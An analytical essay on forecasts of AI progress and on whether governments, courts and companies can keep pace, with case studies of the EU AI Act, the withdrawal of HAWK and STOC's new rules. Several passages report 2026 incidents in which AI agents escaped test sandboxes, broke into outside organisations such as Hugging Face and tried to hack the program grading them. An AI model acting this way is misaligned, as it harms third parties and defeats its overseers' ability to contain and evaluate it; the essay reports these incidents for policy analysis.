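The AI Futures Project is a group of forecasters known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development in 2027. Its members have moved their dates both earlier and later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

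METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). Five days after it appeared, they wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

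They inferred from METR's figures that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and tried several ways of extending the trend.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only simulations that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated | Late 2027 |
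| Staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use data about one company, and some use the same data. The earliest date comes from the simulations in which AI had already sped up research unusually quickly. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the model's dates moved later.

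Lifland and colleagues' August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. They concluded that the model was wrong, but METR's estimate could also be too high. Suppose we trusted the 4% and thought that METR would report such a figure 80% of the time if the true speed-up were that large and 20% of the time if it were smaller. The chance that the speed-up was that large would then be only about 14%. They evidently trust their old model much less than this, which is reasonable given its short track record, but they had not yet found what was wrong with it.

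Jaffe and Sherburn also put a trend from their own data, TasteVal's three-month doubling time, into an earlier version of the AI Futures model. This moved the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and the result depends on which of their trends is used. Improvement in final scores had not sped up, so a forecaster who used that trend would have no reason to bring the date forward.

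## Who says that institutions cannot keep up, and by what reasoning?

Even a correct forecast of AI progress leaves open whether governments, courts and companies could respond in time. Writers have argued for about a century that institutions fall behind technology, but they give different reasons, which call for different remedies.

### Customs and laws change after the machines do

The sociologist William Ogburn gave the classic version of this argument in 1922, more than twenty years before ENIAC. He used the term "adaptive culture" for the laws, customs and policies by which people adjust to material things such as factories and machines. He argued that adaptive culture usually changes later than material conditions do, and he called the delay "cultural lag".

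One of Ogburn's examples is American forestry. Clearing trees did little harm while forests were plentiful and people were few. By about 1875 the population, the railways and industry had grown so much that, in his view, the country should have been conserving its forests on a large scale. Serious conservation did not begin until about 1904, so he put the lag at 25 years or more.

The later date is documented, but the earlier one is a judgement about when policy ought to have changed. Someone who thinks the country needed farmland more than timber until 1890 would calculate a lag of only fourteen years. Ogburn admitted that both dates were hard to determine.

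He also expected the problem to get worse. Inventions are largely new combinations of older ones, so the more there are, the faster new ones appear, and he thought lags would "pile up". Whether they do depends on how many changes an institution can handle at once. Suppose that one invention a year needs a new law and that each law takes ten years to write. A parliament that can work on ten laws at a time will finish each one ten years after the invention. If it can work on only five, its backlog will grow by five laws every decade. Long delays in the past are therefore not evidence that delays will lengthen.

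Gary Marchant, an American legal scholar, argued in 2011 that the law's capacity to keep up with technology is shrinking. He helped establish the term "pacing problem" for this lag in legal institutions, and gave two causes. Many legal frameworks are based on a "static rather than dynamic" view of technology, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust.

Larry Downes, a writer on technology and business, put the contrast more starkly in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009): "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". The two rates he compares are not measured in the same unit. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a calculation fell about seven-trillionfold between 1850 and 2006, but the need for laws did not grow in proportion. Fraud committed with a faster computer, for example, is still fraud and does not need a new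 law. The law has to change when people can do new kinds of things, and Downes's contrast gives no reason to think that new kinds of conduct multiply as fast as computing power.

Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst, extended the point from law to companies, work and politics in *Exponential* (2021). He calls a technology exponential if it improves by more than 10% a year, at roughly constant cost, for several decades. At 10% a year, it would improve about 17-fold in thirty years. His "exponential gap" is the difference between what such technologies make possible and what firms, employment rules and social norms can absorb. The idea is broader than Marchant's but harder to test, because nobody has a measure of how much a social norm can absorb.

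Hartmut Rosa applies the argument to daily life and to democracy. Parliaments need time to hear the people affected, debate and compromise, and they need more of it as societies become more varied. Markets and technologies change faster than parliaments can act, so politics falls behind. Rosa disagrees with Ogburn about the cause, arguing that people who feel short of time want faster technology, which changes how they live and leaves them feeling short of time again. If acceleration causes more acceleration in this way, most of the pressure would remain even if one technology were slowed down.

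### Machines, people and evidence each set a limit

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, worried about a much shorter delay. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that people might understand a machine fully but too late, and that their criticism of it "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared this to a driver who sees a wall but hits it before the brakes take effect. At 30 metres a second, a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 45 metres before touching the brake pedal.

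Wiener was thinking especially of machines that learn, which may develop strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". His argument holds even if technology does not accelerate, as long as machines act faster than their operators. One remedy is a faster brake, such as the stock exchange rules that automatically halt trading when prices fall too far. But someone has to know in advance what should trigger the brake, which is difficult when the machine's strategies are unforeseen.

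Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) is about people's capacity to cope with change. Toffler compared the stress of "too much change in too short a time" to culture shock, and thought that organisations could suffer from it as well as individuals. He drew on medical research that scored people on recent events in their lives, such as a marriage or the death of a spouse, and found more illness among those with high scores. This is some evidence that people have a limit, but weak evidence that technology pushes them past it, since most of the events on such scales have nothing to do with machines.

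In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why even a fast and capable government may act at the wrong time. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, and once the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. His example was a British royal commission from the early years of motoring, which thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. By the time people understood the car's other problems, they had built their towns and jobs around it.

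Suppose that a technology's harms become clear after five years of use, and that people depend on it too heavily to change course after eight. A government then has three years to act. If the technology spreads twice as fast, people become that dependent after four years. A harm that still takes five years to appear, as a slow disease might, appears too late. A harm that becomes visible once a certain number of people use the product appears after two and a half years, which leaves a year and a half to act. Faster spread shortens the window in both cases, but closes it only for the harm that takes a fixed time to appear.

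A writer can believe that law is slow without wanting more of it or wanting it sooner. Collingridge proposed favoring technologies and policies that are easy to reverse, and Downes wanted lawmakers to hold back and let the law adapt gradually.

### A century in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse combine several of these arguments. They expect AI to multiply research effort enough to fit a century of progress into a decade, and ask what the last century would have been like at that speed.

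If the events of 1925 to 2025 had all happened in the ten years after 1925, people would have walked on the moon in 1929. The first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, would have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

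Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

If people had also thought, talked and voted ten times as fast, history would have followed the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people would not speed up, so speeding up technology is like slowing people down. In their second version of the thought experiment, the century still lasts a hundred years, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

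The second version is the better argument. The missile crisis took thirteen days partly because ships needed time to cross the Atlantic and diplomats to exchange messages. Faster research would not by itself make the ships arrive sooner. It would produce new weapons more often, so leaders might face more crises in a decade without each crisis being ten times shorter. They would have less time to learn from one crisis before the next, which is the kind of shortage that the waking-hours version describes.

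MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers could greatly improve decisions, but many institutions follow fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must announce meetings of its advisory committees at least 15 days ahead. In 2020 a key meeting about Pfizer's COVID vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. Legislators can change such rules, and much of the paper's advice is to act early, by removing obstacles to the use of AI in government and designing institutions for new problems. They conclude that institutions will fall behind unless people prepare them, which is a weaker claim than that institutions cannot keep up.

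### Companies that ask for a slower pace

In 2026 several of the companies responsible for the acceleration took up the argument themselves. In June, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow down or briefly halt work on leading AI systems, which would give "societal structures and alignment research" time to keep up. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend.)

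In July employees of several AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan points out that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted governments involved because competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

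The signatories' main concern resembles Wiener's more than Ogburn's. They feared that AI could improve beyond "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", so even the engineers who build it are at risk of falling behind. In personal comments, some added the broader worry that society might not keep up. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that AI might progress "far more quickly than societies and states can adapt".

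Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for slower improvement now. He thought that the same demand had made little sense in 2023, because the AI systems of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. With current systems, he believed, an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

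- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law might forbid it.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

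White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development as safety concerns grow* that other major developers backed the call, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. At the end of the month, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

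By November, Amodei was proposing legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The laws would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. They would also pace development at the frontier and set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In June, however, Anthropic had expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The two positions are compatible only if nobody can yet verify a pause, which was Anthropic's view in June.

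Even people who favour pacing have trouble defining it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take it to mean controlling when developers in a jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. They argue that American rules would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies could imitate or steal would be less advanced. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, believes AI is already advancing too fast for institutions, but complains that no one knows what pacing means or how it would work.

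In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This commercial interest is a good reason to let someone else set the limits, but it does not weaken the argument for having them.

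A harder problem is that the remedy, a pause, also needs institutions, so anyone who thinks institutions are too slow for AI has to explain why they would be quick enough here. Anthropic says that a credible pause would require companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and prove to one another that they had, although training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Earlier arms-control agreements took decades to build, and the company admits that "we don't have that long".

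### Does the law really lag?

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, has argued since the 2000s that the complaint about slow law is usually too vague to act on. She separates four problems that a new technology can cause:

- People may need a special rule that did not exist before, such as a ban on cloning humans.
- They may not know how an existing rule applies, as when a court has to decide whether a text written by a machine has an author.
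- A rule may now cover too much or too little, like a privacy law that protects letters but not emails.
- A rule may have lost its purpose, like one about telegrams.

Someone whose complaint fits none of these may just dislike the present law. The list also helps with Ogburn's difficulty about dates, because a lawyer can often show when a rule stopped covering what it was meant to cover, even if nobody agrees on when a better policy was due.

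On this view, some existing law usually applies to a new technology. Contract, negligence, fraud and property law are general, and courts apply them to new products without waiting for a legislature. The American judge Frank Easterbrook made this case about the internet in 1996. He compared "cyberlaw" to a course on the law of the horse, which would collect cases about people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them, and miss the general principles that apply to all of these cases. He also defended delay, writing that mistakes in legislation are common, and "never more so than when the technology is galloping forward".

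Collingridge's dilemma gives this defence some support. If nobody can foresee a technology's effects, an early law may forbid something harmless and miss the real danger. For example, a royal commission that had acted only on its worries about dust would have tarred the roads without addressing the more serious dangers.

But general law can apply to a problem and still deal with it badly. Before American states passed workers' compensation laws, an injured factory worker could sue the employer. Ogburn cited an Illinois survey in which only 53% of the injured workers who received compensation got it within two years. Legal expenses took between a tenth and a half of what courts awarded. The law applied to these accidents had developed for workplaces with fewer and simpler machines.

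General law also acts mostly after harm has occurred. A lawsuit can compensate someone for a faulty product and make the next manufacturer more careful. It does much less when the damage is more than any company could pay for, or when nobody can identify who caused it. The legal scholars' argument is therefore strong for most AI products but weak for the disasters that worry the advocates of pacing.

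### Slow institutions also slow the technology's effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan dispute a different premise, that AI will transform society whether or not institutions are ready. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announces their new research organisation, they accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they believe the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of its effects more than AI's capability will.

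When an AI system designs a promising drug, the drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years, and then regulators, insurers and doctors have to accept it. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues more generally that the use of AI in safety-critical work lags decades behind its invention. The history of electricity in factories fits this argument well, since owners had to rebuild their plants before they got most of the benefit.

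If this is right, institutional lag partly corrects itself. Suppose regulators need five years to write rules for AI diagnosis and hospitals need eight years to adopt it. The rules are then ready three years early, however fast AI improves.

Kapoor and colleagues use "technological determinism" to mean the belief that superintelligence will simply remove such obstacles. They attribute it to many chief executives of AI companies, and also to critics who treat slower AI progress as the main way to keep society safe. They equally criticize people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed. Slowing change "can buy valuable time", they write, but preserving the status quo for its own sake blocks real improvements, such as self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They would rather ask how to make drug testing faster.

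Their opponents accept much of this. Anthropic grants that even if AI could build its own successors, more intelligence could not reveal what a drug does over decades of use or "hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates". It expects that the pace of life for most people would still depend on these bottlenecks.

### Effects that do not wait for adoption

The two sides disagree about what AI can do before institutions adopt it. The table groups some effects by who has to use AI for them to happen.

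| Effect | Who has to adopt AI first | Consequence of slow institutions |
|---|---|---|
| AI diagnosis in hospitals | Hospitals, insurers and regulators | They delay the effect |
| AI-written homework | Students | Schools respond afterwards |
| Cyberattacks by criminals | The criminals | Slow repairs make the damage worse |
| AI agents that attack outsiders during a test | The developer | Outsiders learn of it afterwards |
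| Automated research at an AI company | The company | Only the company's own bottlenecks delay it |

Slow institutions protect people only in the case in the table's first row. If rules against a new hacking tool take five years, as in the hospital example, and criminals can use the tool the day it comes out, society has no such rules for those five years. Faster AI research also shortens the time before the next tool appears.

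Amodei's main example belongs in the fourth row. In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident shows that AI can have effects outside a company even where nobody has adopted it, but it was too small to offer much support for Amodei's own estimate of future damage.

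A company can use AI to improve its next AI system without waiting for a regulator or customer to act, so the slowness of hospitals and courts does not hold this research back. But companies have organisational limits of their own. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once AI was writing most of the code, and staff had far more new ideas than they could pursue. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research on its own. In their first tests, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that AI agents had produced.

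They also address misuse. They expect highly capable AI to remain widely available, so they put less trust in restricting it and more in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. On this view, slowing the leading companies would help less if other developers soon caught up.

The dispute is clearest in computer security. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software in the first weeks of a programme to look for them, and the bottleneck moved from finding flaws to repairing them. An attacker with a similar system could use a flaw immediately, while defenders have to wait for many organisations to install the repair. Kapoor and colleagues would concentrate on getting those organisations to act faster, and Amodei would also delay the next increase in capability. The case for delay depends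 on whether repairs can catch up in the time gained, and on how soon another developer builds an equally capable system.

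## What do actual cases show about institutions keeping up?

Most writers who say that institutions fall behind technology treat the lag as a single length of time. It is easier to check against real cases if we divide it into four delays:

- Noticing lasts from the start of a change until someone who could act on it recognises it.
- Measuring lasts until someone has figures good enough to act on.
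- Deciding lasts until an institution adopts a rule or policy.
- Enforcing lasts until the institution can make people comply.

The delays can overlap or come in a different order, since a parliament can pass a law about something nobody has measured. They also have different remedies. Hiring more inspectors shortens the delay in enforcement, but it doesn't help a divided legislature agree on a law.

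### Noticing

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that in late May 2026 OpenAI saw its models escaping from a sandbox, a closed test environment, and let the evaluation continue. In July the company disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before. Part of the delay therefore came after OpenAI had seen the evidence.

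OpenAI also took time to recognise what kind of problem it had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the break-in mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies (methods nobody wanted them to use) to solve hard tasks. A company can address a security problem by building a stronger sandbox, but if its models are misaligned, it also has to change how it trains them. OpenAI was slow to notice this even though it built the systems and could watch them directly, so the problem is not limited to governments.

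The European Union's AI Act is a less clear case. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal based its rules on what an AI system was used for. It would have imposed strict duties on software that screened job applicants, for example, but not on spam filters. This left out general-purpose models, which can do both tasks and many others.

Legislators were discussing the gap a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, though they are often said to have discovered it only then. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes them as caught off guard. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, replies that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and others had pointed out the gap in a public consultation in August 2021. Uuk works for the institute and helped shape the rules that later filled the gap, so he has an interest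 in this version. But the Council, which represents the member states' governments, discussed separate treatment for such models from November 2021, which supports his account.

Noticing took four months if we count from the Commission's proposal, and more than a year if we count from the release of GPT-3 in mid-2020, which already showed that one model could do many jobs. As in Ogburn's forestry example, the length of the delay depends on the starting date.

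### Measuring

Official statistics on computer prices show a much longer delay. Nordhaus compared his series on the cost of computing with the American government's price indices. The figures below are logarithmic rates of decline, adjusted for inflation.

| Price index | Period | Decline per year |
|---|---|---|
| Official: computers and peripherals | 1969–2004 | 18.7% |
| Official: personal computers | 1990–2004 | 28.6% |
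| Official: workstations and personal computers, producer prices | 1993–2004 | 31.2% |
| Official: semiconductors, producer prices | 1990–2004 | 50.5% |
| Nordhaus: computing power | 1969–2005 | 50.7% |
| Nordhaus: computing power | 1990–2002 | 57.5% |

Over 35 years, a price decline of 18.7% a year makes a product about 700 times cheaper, and a decline of 50.7% a year makes it about 50 million times cheaper.

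Nordhaus gives two reasons for the gap. First, government statisticians priced the features of a computer, such as its memory, while he priced the work it could do. The model that the Bureau of Labor Statistics designed for desktop computers in 1999 included clock speed and the presence of speakers, but no test of how fast the machine completed a task. Second, computers had come to do much more than compute. In late 2005, a Dell computer that cost $809 contained a processor that cost $218. The other $591 paid for the disk drives, the software, the case and so on.

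The second reason means the official figures were not simply wrong. Suppose the price of a given amount of processing falls by 50% a year, processing makes up 27% of a computer's cost, and the price of everything else falls by 10% a year. The price of the whole computer falls by about 21% a year (0.27 × 50 + 0.73 × 10), close to the official rate. The official semiconductor index, which leaves out the case and the software, fell nearly as fast as Nordhaus's own measure. Much of the gap therefore exists because the official figures measure the price of computers, while Nordhaus measured the price of computing. An economist needs to know which of the two a statistic describes.

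Statisticians also took 18 years to adopt a correction that economists already knew how to make. The economist Gregory Chow published quality-adjusted estimates of computer prices in 1967, but the American national accounts assumed until 1985 that computer prices did not change. Later corrections were partial. The Bureau of Labor Statistics dropped its 1999 model after 2003, and the method that replaced it still had no measure of performance when Nordhaus wrote. The official semiconductor index still fell too slowly in the more recent decades that Hampton studied.

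AI evaluators work much faster, but a new model may come out soon after they publish results for the previous one. Measuring how long a task a new model can complete takes one to two weeks or more, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR published its figure for GPT-5.2 55 days after that model's release, and OpenAI released its next model a day later. The figures for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 came 15 and 36 days after their releases.

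METR's tasks are also becoming too easy. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). By its February progress report, METR considered even the larger set nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. In May, it added Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

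A test near its ceiling can still show that a new model is better than the last, but not by how much. The newsletter Understanding AI made this point about Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of METR's hardest tasks, making it impossible to tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. The choice of statistical method also matters more near the ceiling. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and those for earlier models by less.

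Longer tasks are expensive to build because people have to do them first. A 160-hour task takes one person four working weeks, and METR prefers to average several people's times. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 131 days, raising the test's limit from 16 hours to 160 would keep it useful for about 14 months. Other tests have lasted about as long. According to Anthropic, models went from reproducing about 20% of the published results in CORE-Bench, a test of scientific replication, to saturating it in 15 months.

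METR at least publishes the upper limit of what it can measure, so readers need not mistake reaching that limit for a plateau in AI progress, whereas readers of the national accounts before 1985 had no such warning.

### Deciding and enforcing

The AI Act has the best-documented dates of any case here. The table combines Uuk's account with the legislative histories in the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* and *AI Act* (2025).

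| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| August 2021 | Outside groups point out the gap for general-purpose models | 4 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2022 | The Council adds provisions on general-purpose AI | 20 |
| June 2023 | Parliament adds stricter, tiered rules for such models | 26 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the Act | 32 |
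| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final text | 39 |
| February 2025 | The first eight bans take effect | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin, without fines | 51 |
| July 2026 | An amendment postpones the rules for high-risk systems | 63 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine model developers | 63 |
| October 2026 | The Commission confirms its first requests for information | 66 |
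| December 2026 or January 2027 | Planned start of formal investigations | 68 or 69 |

The Council adopted its provisions within weeks of ChatGPT's release, too soon for the chatbot to have prompted them. Parliament's stricter rules came seven months after the release, and Uuk agrees that ChatGPT made the problem "politically impossible to ignore". ChatGPT therefore seems to have affected what legislators decided more than whether they noticed the problem.

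Enforcement of the Act began 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Negotiators took the first 12 months to agree, and officials took another 8 to finish the text and bring it into force. Legislators wrote the remaining 24 months into the Act as a waiting period so that companies and regulators could prepare. More than half of the delay was therefore deliberate and doesn't show that institutions were unable to act faster.

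In the 12 months that the EU spent negotiating after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI released one new numbered model in its GPT series, GPT-4. Between the agreement and the start of enforcement, it released at least ten, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6. But companies choose their own version numbers, so counting them is a poor way to measure progress. GPT-5, the next whole-number release, came 29 months after GPT-4, nearly as long as the EU took to go from proposal to agreement.

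Legislators also don't necessarily have to pass a new law for each new model. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, and these duties apply to GPT-5.6 just as they would have applied to GPT-4. Legislators left the details to a code of practice, which officials can update without amending the Act. Nearly a thousand stakeholders helped to draft the code, which was published in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed while Meta refused.

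The rules for high-risk systems have fared worse. Companies need technical standards that explain how to comply, and the Commission asked two European standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline of August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and were still working on the rest.

In November 2025 the Commission therefore proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records Parliament's approval on 16 June 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates its publication to 24 July, nine days before the high-risk rules would have begun. The amendment postponed the rules for uses such as screening job applicants to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Job screening was a standard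 example of high risk in 2021, so applicants will have waited more than six and a half years for protection.

The same EU institutions that took 39 months to write the Act amended it in eight. The amendment added a ninth ban, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. By the dates in the European Commission's *AI Act*, this ban took effect in December 2026, about 13 months after the Commission proposed the amendment, compared with 45 months for the first eight bans. Part of the difference is due to adding to an existing law being easier than writing one, but the comparison still shows that the EU's pace is not fixed.

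Enforcement began with the incidents of summer 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Euronews, that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If the investigations open in December, they will start about five months after OpenAI disclosed its breach, which is fairly quick for an authority that got its powers only in August.

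It is unclear whether the Act covers the two incidents. It exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this includes the testing in which both occurred. OpenAI attributes its breach mainly to a research model that it used only internally. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

The exemption was deliberate, and Parliament had supported one in its 2023 position. A broad exemption made sense when experiments were unlikely to hurt anyone outside the laboratory, but it is poorly suited to agents that can break out of it. The institution had the law, staff and powers in place but may still be unable to use them, because the danger appeared in an area legislators had chosen not to regulate. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) described the Act as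 a shift from reactive to proactive governance but doubted that it would be easy to enforce, and so far both judgements look right.

### Two quick responses

HAWK, a method of digitally signing messages to prove who sent them, was a candidate for an American standard designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes how Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Key strength is measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits cuts the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a reduction by a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication, according to a September article on PostQuantum.com.

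The decision to withdraw HAWK took one day, but noticing the weakness took much longer. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding it, and the AI system needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to do so. Enforcement took no time because nobody had deployed HAWK. If banks and phone makers had already built it into their products, the designers could have withdrawn it just as fast, but everyone else would have needed years to replace it.

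The other quick case is STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its programme committee concluded that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and it changed the rules for the next annual conference, in 2027. According to *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, each author may submit at most five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. The committee called these changes experimental.

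We do not yet know whether the rules work. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November 2026. There might have been more without the limit, and the committee cares about understanding as well as numbers. But reviewers now have about twice as many papers to read, so the problem may be growing faster than the rules can contain it.

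In both cases, a small group of experts could decide with almost nobody else's agreement. HAWK's designers could withdraw their own proposal, and a conference committee can set its own rules. The EU had to reconcile the Commission, Parliament and 27 governments, and then wait for standards bodies. Mistakes were also easier to reverse. If the STOC rules fail, the next committee can drop them, whereas companies that have spent millions complying with a law cannot get the money back.

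A clear test of success helped only in the HAWK case. Other cryptographers can check an attack, and if it works, there is little left to dispute. STOC has no agreed test of whether an author understands a paper, but its committee still acted quickly. An institution's control over the decision seems to matter more than its certainty about the answer, although two cases cannot establish that.

### Do the cases add up to a law?

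Almost any response comes after the change that prompted it, so a law of lag must claim more than that institutions respond late. For forecasters, the important claim is that delays grow relative to the speed of technology. The cases give no clear answer on this, partly because the result depends on the unit used to measure delay.

American statisticians took 18 years to adopt adjusted computer prices, while the EU took a little over five years to go from proposing the AI Act to enforcing its rules for models. The delay was shorter in years, but whether it was shorter relative to technological change depends on the measure. By Nordhaus's figures, the cost of computing halved about seven times between 1967 and 1985. The compute used to train leading language models doubles about every five months, which makes twelve doublings between the AI Act's proposal and enforcement, so by this measure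 the delay grew. Computing power per dollar of AI chips, which is closer to what Nordhaus measured, doubled only about three times at the current rate, so by that measure the delay shrank. Both comparisons are limited because correcting a statistic and regulating AI across the EU are very different tasks.

The way we find cases can also bias our conclusions. Suppose that institutions respond to 100 technical changes, 90 of them within a year, and that journalists write mainly about the ten late responses. Anyone who collects cases from the news will conclude that institutions are nearly always late. This section includes HAWK and STOC because they were quick, which creates the opposite bias.

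The speed of a decision is also a poor guide to its quality. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only delayed the problem instead of fixing it. If that is right, enforcing the original rules on schedule would have been prompt but wrong. People who want the protections can agree with Raposo on every date and will still see the eight-month amendment as a fast decision in the wrong direction.

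To measure institutional delays fairly, researchers would first list technical changes before they know how institutions responded. They would also need a written rule for when each delay begins, so that nobody can choose between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT as the starting point after seeing the result. The list should include changes that existing law handled, because leaving them out would mean assuming that every new technology needs a new rule.

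Researchers would also have to include unfinished cases. If they studied responses to a January 2025 change in December 2026, every completed response would have taken less than two years, because no more time had passed. Averaging only the completed responses would make recent institutions look fast, even if they had left many problems untouched. Someone who did not time the responses should judge whether they worked, preferably without knowing how long each one took.
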